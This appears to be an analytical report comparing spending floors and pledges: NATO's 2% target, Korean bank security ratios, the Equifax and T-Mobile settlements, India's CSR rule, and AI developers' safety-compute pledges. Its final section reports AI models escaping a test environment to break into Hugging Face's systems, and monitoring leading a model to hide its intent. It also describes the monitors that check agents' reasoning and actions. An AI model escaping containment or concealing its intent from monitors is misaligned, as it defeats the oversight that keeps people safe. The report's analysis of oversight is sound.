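A before-and-after comparison has the same weakness here as it does for budgets, so the study also compares members with countries outside NATO. One comparison group contains all of these countries, another only the American allies among them, and a third the EU countries plus the American allies that sanctioned Russia over Crimea. Members' tonnage fell relative to all three. Before 2014, total tonnage had moved in parallel across members and the comparison groups, but tonnage relative to GDP had not, so the study reports these comparisons only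 for total tonnage. According to the study, the ideal comparison group would be countries as worried about Russia and as sure of American protection at sea as NATO members are, but no such group exists.

The decline looks real, but the pledge may not have caused it. A warship takes many years to order and build, so a navy's size in 2017 depends heavily on decisions made long before the Wales pledge, including cuts after the financial crisis. A single ship can also change a navy's tonnage substantially, as in 2019, when Norway's rose by about 40% because it commissioned one supply vessel.

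Fear of a land war may also have caused the decline in tonnage. The study found less tonnage relative to GDP in members more exposed to Russia, as one would expect if their money was going to armies. It counters that European strategy documents also called for stronger navies after 2014, and that NATO never agreed a division of labour that would explain the decline. It adds that even if allies did turn to land forces, they could do so only because they trusted the American navy. That may be true, but then falling tonnage would support the theory whichever motive caused it.

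NATO keeps members' targets secret, so outsiders can't check whether the smaller fleets left the alliance with fewer ships than it needed. The finding still shows a gap in the pledge. Neither the 2% nor the 20% guideline specifies which equipment to buy, so a member could meet both without building any ships.

The Wales pledge also set no minimum for operations and maintenance, which covers fuel, spare parts and training. In his summary for the CDA Institute, Becker warned that forces without this spending can become a hollow shell. He added that members which had spent little on it quickly ran down their stocks when they began supplying Ukraine. As evidence, he compared maintenance spending with aid to Ukraine, both as shares of GDP. The countries nearest Russia had reasons to spend heavily on both, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

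Total spending is still a useful measure. Becker and his co-authors wrote in War on the Rocks that it predicts a country's combined stock of major weapons (ships, aircraft, land weapons and missiles) very well. But a country's total spending can rise while one part of it falls, so an alliance that needs a particular thing has to ask for it specifically.

### Comparing the designs

| Study | Comparison | What else could produce the result |
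|---|---|---|
| Becker, *Pledge and Forget?* | Denmark and Norway with Finland and Sweden; NATO with EU members | Other effects of NATO membership; one large purchase; different levels of fear in the wider comparison |
| Blum and Potrafke | Members below 2% with earlier years and with members above 2% | Crimea; recovery from budget cuts; distance from Russia |
| Becker and colleagues, *Setting targets* | Members with different exposure and costs | Governments doing what they already wanted |
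| *Gunboats and butter* | Coastal members before and after 2014, and with non-members | Older shipbuilding decisions; a shift to land forces |

The Nordic comparison comes closest to isolating the pledge's effect, because it is the only study in which countries outside NATO faced much the same danger as members. It makes it more likely than not that the pledge raised spending. Blum and Potrafke's results also suggest an increase, but they would look similar if Russia's annexation of Crimea had caused all of it.

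No effect size is reliable enough to use for another pledge. The 9.8 points can't be applied to NATO as a whole, because the average gives Latvia as much weight as Germany, and spending grew fastest in small countries near Russia. The combined share for Europe and Canada rose only from 1.40% of GDP in 2014 to 1.48% in 2018. If it would otherwise have stayed level, the pledge and everything else that happened after 2014 raised it by 0.08 points. If it would have kept falling by 3.8% a year, it would have been about 1.20% by 2018, and the combined effect was 0.28 points. The pledge accounts for an unknown part of either figure.

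It may be impossible to divide the total between the pledge and the threat if real governments behave like the five members in the earlier example, who spent only when they faced both an invasion and a penalty. A study could detect this pattern by checking whether the pledge had more effect in threatened countries than in safe ones, but it would need threatened countries that had made no pledge.

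Blum and Potrafke's data end in 2018, the naval data in 2019 and Becker's data on the Nordic divergence in 2020, so none of these results covers the surge in spending that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The 5% commitment will be hard to test because there are few, if any, countries that fear Russia as much as Poland does but have made no spending pledge. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, and the only EU countries still outside it are Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta.

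## Spending floors and security disclosure in companies

No court can fine a NATO member for missing the 2% spending target, and researchers have few countries outside the alliance to compare members with. Companies provide better evidence on both points. American courts can enforce some companies' promises to spend a minimum on security, and India's parliament imposed a spending floor on only some firms, so researchers can compare them with the rest.

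### Sums announced at the White House

At a White House meeting on 25 August 2021, Google pledged to invest $10 billion in cybersecurity over five years, and Microsoft pledged $20 billion. No court or regulator required them to. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet Biden Administration and Private Sector Leaders Announce Ambitious Initiatives* (2021), Google's money was for securing the software supply chain, improving open-source security and expanding "zero-trust" programs, in which a network checks every request, including those from inside it.

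Each pledge has a sum and a deadline but no denominator. Each also lacks a baseline, a statement of what the company would have spent anyway. The fact sheet gives none for Google, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave none in the tweet reproduced in OnMSFT's *White House Big Tech promise to raise the bar on cyber security*. A promise of $20 billion over five years adds $5 billion if the company already planned to spend $3 billion a year on security, but nothing if it planned to spend $4 billion a year. Its accounts would look the same in both cases.

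The pledge's purpose is also loosely defined. Nadella said the money would "advance our security solutions". Microsoft sells security software, so it could count the cost of developing products for sale as well as protecting its own network. Better products may improve everyone's security, but Microsoft would have commercial reasons to build them without a pledge.

At the same meeting, IBM promised to train 150,000 people in cybersecurity over three years, which is closer to an output measure than a spending pledge is. IBM would still supply the count, and a short online course might qualify, but an outsider would know what to ask for. Google and Microsoft's five-year pledge period ended in August 2026, but even a full list of their spending wouldn't show how much they would have spent anyway.

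### South Korea's minimum shares

South Korea's financial regulator set ratios instead of sums. Choi, Yun and Lee (2014), in *A Study on IT Outsourcing Policy Based on Operational Risks*, traced them to a series of large incidents at financial firms in 2011, after which the government rewrote its rules on electronic finance. The new rules, known as the 5-5-7 standard, had three parts:

- at least 5% of a firm's staff should work in IT
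- at least 5% of those IT workers should work in security
- at least 7% of the IT budget should go to security

The security staff ratio applies only to IT workers, so the two ratios together require very few security specialists. A firm with 1,000 employees needs 50 IT workers and two or three security specialists, about 0.25% of its staff. A credit cooperative with 20 employees needs one IT worker and 0.05 of a security specialist.

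The standard lapsed on 1 January 2020. The Financial Security Institute, which supports security work at Korean financial firms, immediately reissued it as voluntary guidance, according to Hankyung.com's *금융보안원, 'IT 예산 7%이상 보안에 편성' 등 자율기준 제시*. By then the average firm was well above the minimum. In June 2019 security specialists made up 10.2% of financial firms' IT staff, and security took 10.6% of their IT budgets. Asia Business Daily's *Last Year Financial Institutions' IT Budget 7.2 Trillion Won* cites central bank figures that put the 2019 budget share slightly lower, at 9.8%.

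An average can hide firms below the minimum, which are the firms a floor is meant to raise. Still, the figures show that a floor doesn't always lead every firm to spend only the minimum. There is also no sign that spending collapsed after the standard lapsed. In 2026 the five largest commercial banks allocated between 9.1% and 12.2% of their IT budgets to security, according to Segye Ilbo's *KB국민은행 860억 vs 신한은행 405억* (2026). This is only a rough comparison, because five big banks aren't the whole industry. None of the five reaches the 13–14% that the head of the Financial Security Institute now wants, as he told Asia Business Daily in *Security Investment Determines Financial Digital Competitiveness*.

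Officials had meanwhile lost faith in detailed rules of any kind. In October 2022 a fire at a data centre disrupted the services of Kakao, a large Korean internet company. Two months later the Financial Services Commission (FSC), which writes the rules for financial firms, discussed a plan to write broad principles on staff, budgets and systems into law and abolish the detailed rules. Asia Business Daily reported that firms would instead face fines after an incident. When the FSC (2024) proposed new rules, it repeated the complaint that the old ones had encouraged firms to respond passively.

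### Budgets and actual spending

The 7% minimum applied to budgets, and Korean banks have recently spent much less on security than they budgeted. Seoul Shinmun's *은행들 “사이버 위협 대응” 말뿐* (2026) published figures that an opposition lawmaker had obtained from the financial supervisor for eight banks. Their combined security budgets rose 21% between 2023 and 2025, from 328 billion won to 398 billion (about $295 million). But the share they spent fell from 74.5% to 69.0%, so their spending rose only about 12%.

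The banks said that some projects took longer than expected, which moved part of the spending into the following year. This is plausible for any one year, but if it were the whole explanation, spending carried over from 2023 and 2024 should have raised the 2025 total, unless the banks also kept starting longer projects.

The gap between budgeted and actual spending affects how companies rank. In 2025 Woori Bank had the largest security budget of the five big commercial banks but spent the third-largest amount. Hana Bank had the fourth-largest budget, spent all of it, and ranked first in actual spending.

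It could also determine whether a bank meets a floor. KB Kookmin Bank allocated 9.9% of its 2026 IT budget to security, above the old 7% floor. But it expects to spend only 60.4% of that allocation, or about 6% of the IT budget, according to The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026). Security's share of actual IT spending would be higher if the bank also underspends the rest of its IT budget. NATO's July 2026 revisions revealed the same problem, showing that three members had spent less than they planned.

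Reported figures for a bank's security budget can differ between sources. KB Kookmin's 2025 budget was 67.6 billion won in the supervisor's data but 43.3 billion in Herald Business's *개인정보 유출 과징금 ‘3배’ 뛰고 CEO 책임까지* (2026), probably because the two figures use different definitions of security spending.

### Spending and breaches

In autumn 2026, hackers stole customer data from several of these banks, in attacks that may have involved AI. The table below shows the leaks alongside the banks' security spending, using figures from Segye Ilbo, Seoul Shinmun and The Korea Times.

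| Bank | Security share of IT budget, 2026 | Security spending in 2025, billion won | Share of 2025 security budget spent | Customers whose data leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 12.2% | 53.0 | 100% | 89 |
| NH NongHyup | 10.5% | 48.1 | 63.9% | – |
| Woori | 9.9% | 42.3 | 53.8% | none reported |
| KB Kookmin | 9.9% | 39.3 | 58.1% | 2,210 |
| Shinhan | 9.1% | 31.7 | 69.9% | about 25,000 |

The two banks that spent least lost the most data, which is consistent with the case for minimum spending. But this is only five banks and one wave of attacks. One unpatched system can expose thousands of customers at a bank that spends heavily, and attackers may have tried some banks harder than others. Newspim's *박성훈 "해킹 논란 속 금융사 보안예산 69.6%집행"* (2026) warned against blaming particular breaches on budget cuts or underspending. It also reported that the 20 financial firms with the most IT failures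 had spent 69.6% of their 2025 security budgets, almost exactly the same share as the eight banks. Underspending therefore doesn't distinguish the firms with the most failures, though the two groups overlap.

Woori expects to spend more on security in 2026 than in 2025, so it is not a counterexample, even though it cut its security budget by 22% and says it blocked the attacks. It expects to spend about 54 billion won, or 87% of the smaller budget, up from 42 billion won in 2025.

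Breach counts are also a flawed measure of results. KB Kookmin first estimated that 119 customers were affected, but the number later rose to 2,210. In the first days after the attack, KB Kookmin and Hana would have appeared to have done about equally well.

Much larger security budgets came only after the breaches had done their damage, as with defence spending after 2022. Shinhan plans to allocate 115 billion won to security in 2027, nearly 2.8 times its 2026 budget, and Hana plans to allocate 100 billion. Given the banks' record, it would be wise to wait for figures on what they actually spend.

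More money may not fix the staffing problem either. The Korea Times reported that 17 of KB Kookmin's 1,673 IT workers, or 1%, were dedicated security specialists. The old standard would have required about 84, if it counted only dedicated staff. The chief security officers of all four banks the newspaper examined also held other jobs (KB Kookmin's held five posts). Only Woori could name an occasion in the past three years when its security officer had suspended or vetoed a decision.

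### Disclosure and fines

Under a South Korean scheme, companies publish their security spending and staff numbers through the Korea Internet & Security Agency. Banks, insurers and card companies are exempt but may take part voluntarily, according to Seoul Shinmun's *탈탈 털려야 보인다* (2026). The public knows the banks' figures mainly because lawmakers asked the supervisor for them.

Yeom Heung-youl, an emeritus professor of information security at Soonchunhyang University, wants the financial industry to disclose more. He argues that firms would compete to invest if people could compare spending shares across similar firms. This fits the theory that firms underspend partly because customers can't see what they spend. But the comparison has to use actual spending, because banks that published only their budgets could compete by announcing large ones.

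Lim Jong-in, an emeritus professor at Korea University, doubts that compliance with existing rules can keep up with AI, whose abilities he says double every six months. He too wants companies to treat security as a way to compete, so the two professors differ mainly on how much rules can help. A bill to strengthen disclosure and make chief executives more clearly responsible has been before parliament since November 2025. A committee took it up in March 2026, but it was still pending there in October.

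Parliament raised the maximum fine for a serious data leak from 3% to 10% of a company's revenue, and the privacy regulator has been able to apply the new limit since 11 September 2026. The higher limit applies if the company was deliberately or grossly negligent and either leaked data repeatedly within three years or harmed at least 10 million people. Hwawoo, a Korean law firm, noted that the revised law also names the chief executive as the person ultimately responsible.

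A company can reduce its fine by up to 40% if it has kept investing in budgets, staff and equipment for privacy protection. The law brings back an input measure without setting a floor. For a company facing a fine of 100 billion won, a record of steady investment could reduce the fine by 40 billion won. If the chance of such a fine is 2% a year, the expected value of the discount is 0.8 billion won a year, which is small compared with a big bank's security budget. The discount could still lead companies to label more of their spending as security, because relabelling is easy. Herald Business reported that banks were already preparing to qualify for the reduction. But an official who examines the claim after a leak will have a reason to ask what the money achieved.

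### Floors in court settlements

A 2017 breach at Equifax, an American company that collects people's credit histories, affected 147 million consumers. Equifax had failed to fix a known flaw in its web software, according to Dark Reading's *2017 Data Breach Will Cost Equifax at Least $1.38 Billion*. To settle the resulting claims, the company accepted a court order to spend at least $1 billion on data security and related technology over five years. Security Magazine reported that an independent assessor would audit its compliance and that the court could enforce the order.

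The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, secured closely related terms in its order against Equifax. The company's board, or a board committee, must certify every year that Equifax has complied with the order. Every two years an outside assessor examines the security programme, and must take independent samples, interview employees, review documents and cite the evidence for each conclusion. NATO is not known to check its members' spending figures nearly as closely.

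The $1 billion is a total, and none of it has to be new spending. MLex's *Equifax set to pay out most expensive data breach settlement to date* reported that Equifax would spend $1.25 billion over three years. The $1.25 billion may have been the company's own plan, and the $1 billion the amount the court could enforce. If so, the floor was lower than what Equifax already expected to spend, and the company would meet it about two years early. The order would still protect against a change of mind, but it would not have produced additional spending.

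T-Mobile, an American mobile phone company, accepted a spending floor that was meant to cover new money. In 2021 hackers stole data on at least 76.6 million people from the company. Cybersecurity Dive counted the theft as T-Mobile's fifth publicly acknowledged security incident in three years. In July 2022 T-Mobile told investors that it had agreed to pay $350 million to settle customers' claims, and to commit to "an aggregate incremental spend" of $150 million on data security and related technology in 2022 and 2023. It did not admit liability.

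*T-Mobile to Pay $500 Million to Settle Claims Related to 2021 Breach*, by the American law firm Hunton, explained that the $150 million had to come on top of T-Mobile's "budgeted baseline". If the baseline were $200 million a year, T-Mobile would have to spend $550 million over the two years. This is a better design than Equifax's because existing spending doesn't count towards the required amount.

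However, the baseline comes from the company's own budget, which may understate what it would have spent anyway. If T-Mobile would have spent $250 million a year without the settlement but had budgeted $200 million, the true increase over the two years would be $50 million, not $150 million. The second year's budget is easier to adjust, since the company could still be working on it after signing. A fixed baseline, such as average spending in the three years before the breach, would be harder to adjust, but any growth the company had already planned would count towards the required increase.

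Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile US in $500m Pact to Settle Suit Over Cyberattack* (2022) added that T-Mobile had already included the $150 million in its published financial forecasts. The company may have expected the settlement and budgeted for it, so this doesn't prove that it would have spent the money anyway. But an investor comparing the forecasts from before and after the announcement would have found no extra spending.

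The customers' lawyers, rather than an assessor like Equifax's, check T-Mobile's compliance. Android Central's *T-Mobile to pay $350M to settle a class-action lawsuit* reported that the company must give them information to confirm that it has dealt with the breach. The lawyers know the case and can go back to court, but they are not auditors and have less to gain from pursuing a shortfall once their clients have been paid. The public learns less from this arrangement than from a NATO table, even though T-Mobile's promise is more enforceable than a NATO pledge.

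Equifax and T-Mobile both made these commitments after major data breaches, when regulators and customers had the most leverage over them. Their spending floors therefore can't show whether a minimum would have prevented the breaches. It is also hard to tell from these cases whether a minimum raises spending, because a company that has just lost the data of tens of millions of people has other reasons to spend more.

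### India's 2% rule

India's Companies Act of 2013 comes closest to an experiment, though it concerns spending on social causes rather than security. From the financial year ending in March 2015, it directed larger firms to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), in areas such as education, health or the environment. The rule covered any firm that passed one of three thresholds. The lowest in practice was a net profit of 50 million rupees (about $770,000).

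A firm that spent less than the minimum could comply by publishing its reasons. The government could penalise a firm that neither spent the minimum nor explained why, but only by 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each further day. A full year of non-compliance would cost the firm about $5,750, and each responsible officer the same amount. India later replaced the option to explain with penalties for not spending, so the results below apply only to the original rule.

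Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, used the thresholds to separate the law's effect from other changes affecting Indian firms. They compared firms covered by the law with firms too small to be covered, before and after it took effect, as Becker did with Nordic countries. The data include nearly 4,000 firms from 2012 to 2015.

Covered firms increased their CSR spending by about 6 million rupees more than the others did. The share of them that spent anything rose by 33 percentage points. Most firms had not been required to disclose CSR spending before 2015, and Dharmapala and Khanna treated a missing figure as zero. Some apparent new spenders may therefore have been spending already without reporting it, which would make the law look more effective than it was. Dharmapala and Khanna still found an increase, of about 10 million rupees,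 when they kept only firms that had reported a figure.

The data are better for the largest firms because the securities regulator required India's top 100 companies to disclose their CSR spending a year early. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 profitable companies in this group.

| Spending in 2014 | Firms | Share of profit, 2014 | Share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (billion rupees) | Total, 2015 (billion rupees) |
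|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |

Firms below the minimum increased their CSR spending by 8.5 billion rupees, while firms at or above it cut theirs by 3.4 billion, cancelling 40% of the increase. Only ten firms were at or above the minimum, but they had provided more than half of all CSR spending in the sample. An average across both groups would make the law look successful and hide the cuts by the most generous firms.

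This could have happened without the law, because a firm that spends an unusually large amount one year will often spend less the next. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this by looking at the 45 firms below 2%. If firms had only been drifting back towards the typical 2014 level of about 1%, those between 1% and 2% should have cut their spending. Instead, they raised it by 0.4 percentage points.

That test is sound for those firms, but it leaves out the ten that made the cuts, some of which may just have had an exceptional 2014. The shape of the distribution is stronger evidence. The firms were widely spread in 2014, but in 2015 a large cluster appeared at 2%, with firms moving there from both above and below. Chance doesn't explain why they would gather at the number in the law. The researchers were still cautious because the sample was small and the rule applied to every large firm, leaving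 none for comparison.

They suggest that the high spenders had been spending to build a reputation. Suppose a firm spends 4% of its profit on good causes while its competitors spend nothing, so customers can see the difference. Once the law requires the competitors to spend 2%, the firm might have to spend 8% to stand out as much as before. It may decide this isn't worth the money and drop to 2% with everyone else. A simpler possibility is that managers took the number in the law as the right amount.

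Some of the new spending may also have replaced advertising. After the law took effect, covered firms became less likely to report any advertising spending. Dharmapala and Khanna read this as a sign that firms treated good causes and advertising as two ways to buy goodwill, and moved money from advertising to good causes. The result was weaker among smaller firms. The law tried to require additional spending by excluding what a firm would have spent in the normal course of business, but an official who checks a donation to a school can't tell from it whether the firm cut its advertising.

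Of 53 large firms with usable data, about a third spent 2% or more, and nearly all the others used the option to explain. Many said the rule was new or they had struggled to find suitable causes in time, and several promised to make up the shortfall later. Dharmapala and Khanna found most of the explanations thin. Even so, the firms that had been below 2% nearly doubled their average share in a year, though they faced almost no threat of punishment. Having to publish a figure and a reason seems to have been enough to move them part of the way to 2%.

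When the government first announced the plan in August 2010, as an outright requirement, share prices of firms just above the profit threshold fell 2.6% to 3.3% relative to firms just below it. A firm that gives up 2% of its profit every year should lose about 2% of its value, so investors apparently expected the firms to get almost nothing back from the spending and to pay for some paperwork too.

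Security spending may differ in this respect, because a bank that cuts its security budget to the legal minimum bears part of the risk itself. This helps to explain why Korean financial firms averaged over 10% when the rule required 7%. Firms are more likely to treat a minimum as a maximum when the benefits go mostly to other people and the firm gains mainly in reputation, as with the Indian firms that had been giving the most.

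## What AI developers have promised and disclosed about safety spending

AI developers have promised much less about safety spending than Equifax did about security. Equifax also had to satisfy an outside assessor and answer to a court, while outsiders have no comparable way to check what AI developers do. The largest promise by an AI developer was OpenAI's July 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute to a safety problem. Most of what the public knows about the outcome comes from anonymous sources.

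### The July 2023 pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company hoped to solve the problem within four years and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

OpenAI's pledge had a purpose, a minimum, a denominator and a deadline, but no commitment to report publicly. The denominator, OpenAI's total compute, was unusual because it was fixed on the day of the announcement. OpenAI was therefore promising a fixed amount of compute, whereas a pledge to spend 2% of GDP grows with the economy. The announcement didn't give the total, so outsiders couldn't work out the amount.

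Even OpenAI's own researchers may not have known what the pledge meant. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) cited a source who said the pledge never came with a clear way to calculate it. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The pledge's word "secured" is also vague, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

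Safety work would get very different amounts of compute under these readings. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and its total then doubled every year. The table shows the number of units for safety work under each reading, with the share of that year's total in brackets.

| Year | Total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | Most in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
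| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 16 (2%) |
| All four | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 20 (1.3%) |

OpenAI would need 300 units to give the work 20% of its compute in each of those years, while the most generous reading of the pledge requires 80.

The annual doubling in this example is an assumption, and probably too slow. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year earlier, so its compute was growing faster than the world's. Its rival Anthropic spent 3.8 times as much on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier, according to figures in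 The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If OpenAI's compute quadrupled every year, the 20 units would be 0.3% of its total by the fourth year.

A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 would have been a remarkable amount to devote to one research problem, and a company that can't predict its growth has good reason to promise a fixed amount based on what it already has. But that amount becomes a smaller share of the total as OpenAI adds computing power, so the 20% figure is accurate for the first year at most.

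### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, and moved its remaining staff of about 25 to other work. Kahn spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

The sources said the team's compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but senior executives routinely refused the team's requests. The sources also said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

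One of the team's two leaders, Jan Leike, supported part of this account under his own name. After resigning, he wrote on X that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He gave no percentage, so his posts don't show how large the shortage was. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

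The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work after Altman did. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Either way, the team seems to have depended on Sutskever's standing inside the company to get the compute OpenAI had publicly promised. A fixed line in the quarterly budget would have reduced that dependence.

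Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because some feared for their jobs and others feared losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back those shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and he was having it changed. While the provision was in place, the people best able to check the pledge could lose a great deal of money by talking about it. Readers can't judge the motives of unnamed sources, but six of them agreed on the main point, which is fairly strong evidence.

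In 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team's actual allocation was between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned online summary. This figure is much more precise than what Kahn's sources said and consistent with it, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the total. If the total had already doubled since July 2023, 1–2% of it would be 2–4% of the original amount. The age of the chips also matters, because a team with 2% of the chips has only about 1% of the computing capacity if its chips run at half the average speed.

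OpenAI's announcement did not rule out delivering most of the compute in the fourth year. If that was the plan, the company could have provided only 1% or 2% in the first year and still been on schedule when it closed the team. This isn't a natural reading, because OpenAI wanted the problem solved within the same four years, and compute that mostly arrives at the end comes too late for most of the experiments.

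Responding in the New Yorker to complaints that his commitments shift, Altman said that he works in a field where "things change extremely quickly", as quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site. That is a reasonable defence of changing a research plan but a weaker one of missing a spending floor, which is meant to protect the money when plans change.

The magazine also described an older promise in OpenAI's charter, to give up resources to any competitor that came closer to building safe, human-level AI. In 2019 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, found that a deal with Microsoft let it block any merger, which would have made the promise hard to keep. Mowshowitz, who went through the article closely in his newsletter *OpenAI #16*, relates that Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei runs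 a competitor and isn't a neutral witness, but the episode shows how a later contract can undermine a public promise. Promises of compute face the same problem, because customers who have paid for it have a legal claim that a research team lacks.

### What the 20% was for

In a 2024 reply to American senators, OpenAI described the 20% pledge as covering AI safety generally, whereas Kahn's sources had treated it as the Superalignment team's allocation.

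The original announcement partly supports each version. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute, so compute used elsewhere in the company could count. But it pledged the 20% for superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems that are far smarter than people to do what people intend. It described the new team's work as additional to its existing work to make ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, bias and disinformation. OpenAI was therefore right that the compute didn't all belong to one team, but wrong if it meant that any safety work would count.

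The wider purpose makes the floor much easier to meet. Suppose OpenAI was already using 12 units a year to test ChatGPT and block misuse. It would have to add 20 units if only superintelligence alignment counts, but only eight if all safety work does. Governments have similarly counted coast guards and pensions towards defence spending, although they had a written definition of what qualified.

| Question | Documented | Alleged | OpenAI's position |
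|---|---|---|---|
| How much did OpenAI promise? | 20% of compute secured by July 2023, over four years | The team never learned how to calculate it | – |
| What was it for? | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing | The Superalignment team | AI safety generally |
| How much did the team get? | Leike wrote that it was sometimes short of compute | Nowhere near 20% (Fortune); 1–2% (New Yorker) | Did not answer Fortune |

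OpenAI could resolve most of the uncertainty about its compute pledge by publishing how much compute it had secured in July 2023 and how much it has used for alignment since. The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027, so in theory OpenAI still has time to provide any compute still due.

The pledge may have had some effect even if OpenAI broke it. The company formed a new team around it, led by two of its best-known researchers, who might have had even less compute without the pledge. But OpenAI also used the announcement to ask machine learning experts to apply, and the promise of so much compute must have helped to attract them. A company can get this recruiting benefit as soon as it makes a promise, well before anyone asks whether it kept it.

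### OpenAI's other 20%

In August 2026 OpenAI published another figure of about 20%, this time for the cost of monitoring its own models. The monitoring followed a breach in July, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, software reads the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and other programs watch the model's internal state. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and it stops the run if staff can't clear the case in that time.

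OpenAI said monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. If 10 of every 100 units of OpenAI's compute run monitored models, monitoring takes another 2 of those 100 units, or 2% of the total. Even if OpenAI used all its compute to run and monitor these models, monitoring would take only about 17% of the total, because every 100 units of monitored work would need another 20 for monitoring, and 20 out of 120 is about 17%.

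The real share is probably well below that. The system covers training and tests in which the newest models can use tools, plus all use of Astra, which OpenAI had not released at the time. A spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research. As The Next Web noted, OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it now monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate a safety share from the 20%.

The monitoring also has a different purpose from the 2023 pledge. It counts as safety compute, but it mostly guards existing models and does little to solve the problem the Superalignment team was working on. OpenAI's earlier research found that this kind of monitoring doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent.

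If monitoring counts towards a spending floor, a developer's safety share can move in the wrong direction. The share goes up when the developer runs more high-risk models, because it has to monitor more, and goes down when its engineers find a way to monitor equally well at half the cost.

At the same time, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. This may have been its most expensive safety measure that summer. A pause uses no safety compute, but it would raise safety's share of the compute in use. If a company uses 6 of its 100 units of compute for safety and leaves 30 units of training capacity idle, safety's share rises from 6% to 8.6%. Similarly, France's defence spending came close to 2% of GDP in 2020 largely because GDP fell.

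### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI, though it has only reported the share of compute it uses for safety work and has not promised a particular share. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2026, proposes that developers report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how they divide up their compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July went to safety work.

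A single week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose it. Developers do much of their safety testing shortly before releasing a model, so a week before a release and a week in the middle of a big training run could give very different shares. A yearly average would be harder to influence.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* added that the company considers the estimate conservative. Anthropic also cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people than on machines. Ten researchers who spend a month reading a model's output use very little compute, while one automated test may use a lot. A developer could therefore use 6% of its research compute for safety but assign a much larger share of its researchers to it.

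Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, and journalists disagreed about what it measures. According to Mint and Business Today, 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) interpreted it as the share of all research compute used for research carried out by AI, which would not measure safety work. All three agree on the 6%, so that figure is safer to use.

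It is also unclear whether the 6% includes the monitoring of Anthropic's own agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time, and an automated monitor checked every action before they took it. Over the month, the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 out of a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged around 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people looked at about 50 of those.

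These counts are better evidence than a budget of what the monitoring achieves, but they are hard to interpret. If the number of blocked actions fell by half next year, the agents might be behaving better or the monitor might be missing more. To tell which, somebody would have to plant bad actions and see how many the monitor caught.

Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar figures but, according to Business Today, sees the lack of a standard method as an obstacle. The obstacle is serious because safety research overlaps with product development, so two developers doing the same research might report 3% and 10%.

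The 6% figure is still useful because Anthropic published it when it had no minimum to meet, and so had less reason to stretch the definition than a company that has already promised 10%. NATO had the same advantage when it tightened its definition of defence spending in 2004. If Anthropic or a regulator later sets a minimum, the July estimate could serve as a baseline, as long as Anthropic keeps counting the same things. A company that cares about its reputation for safety still has some reason to report a high number, so an outside check matters.

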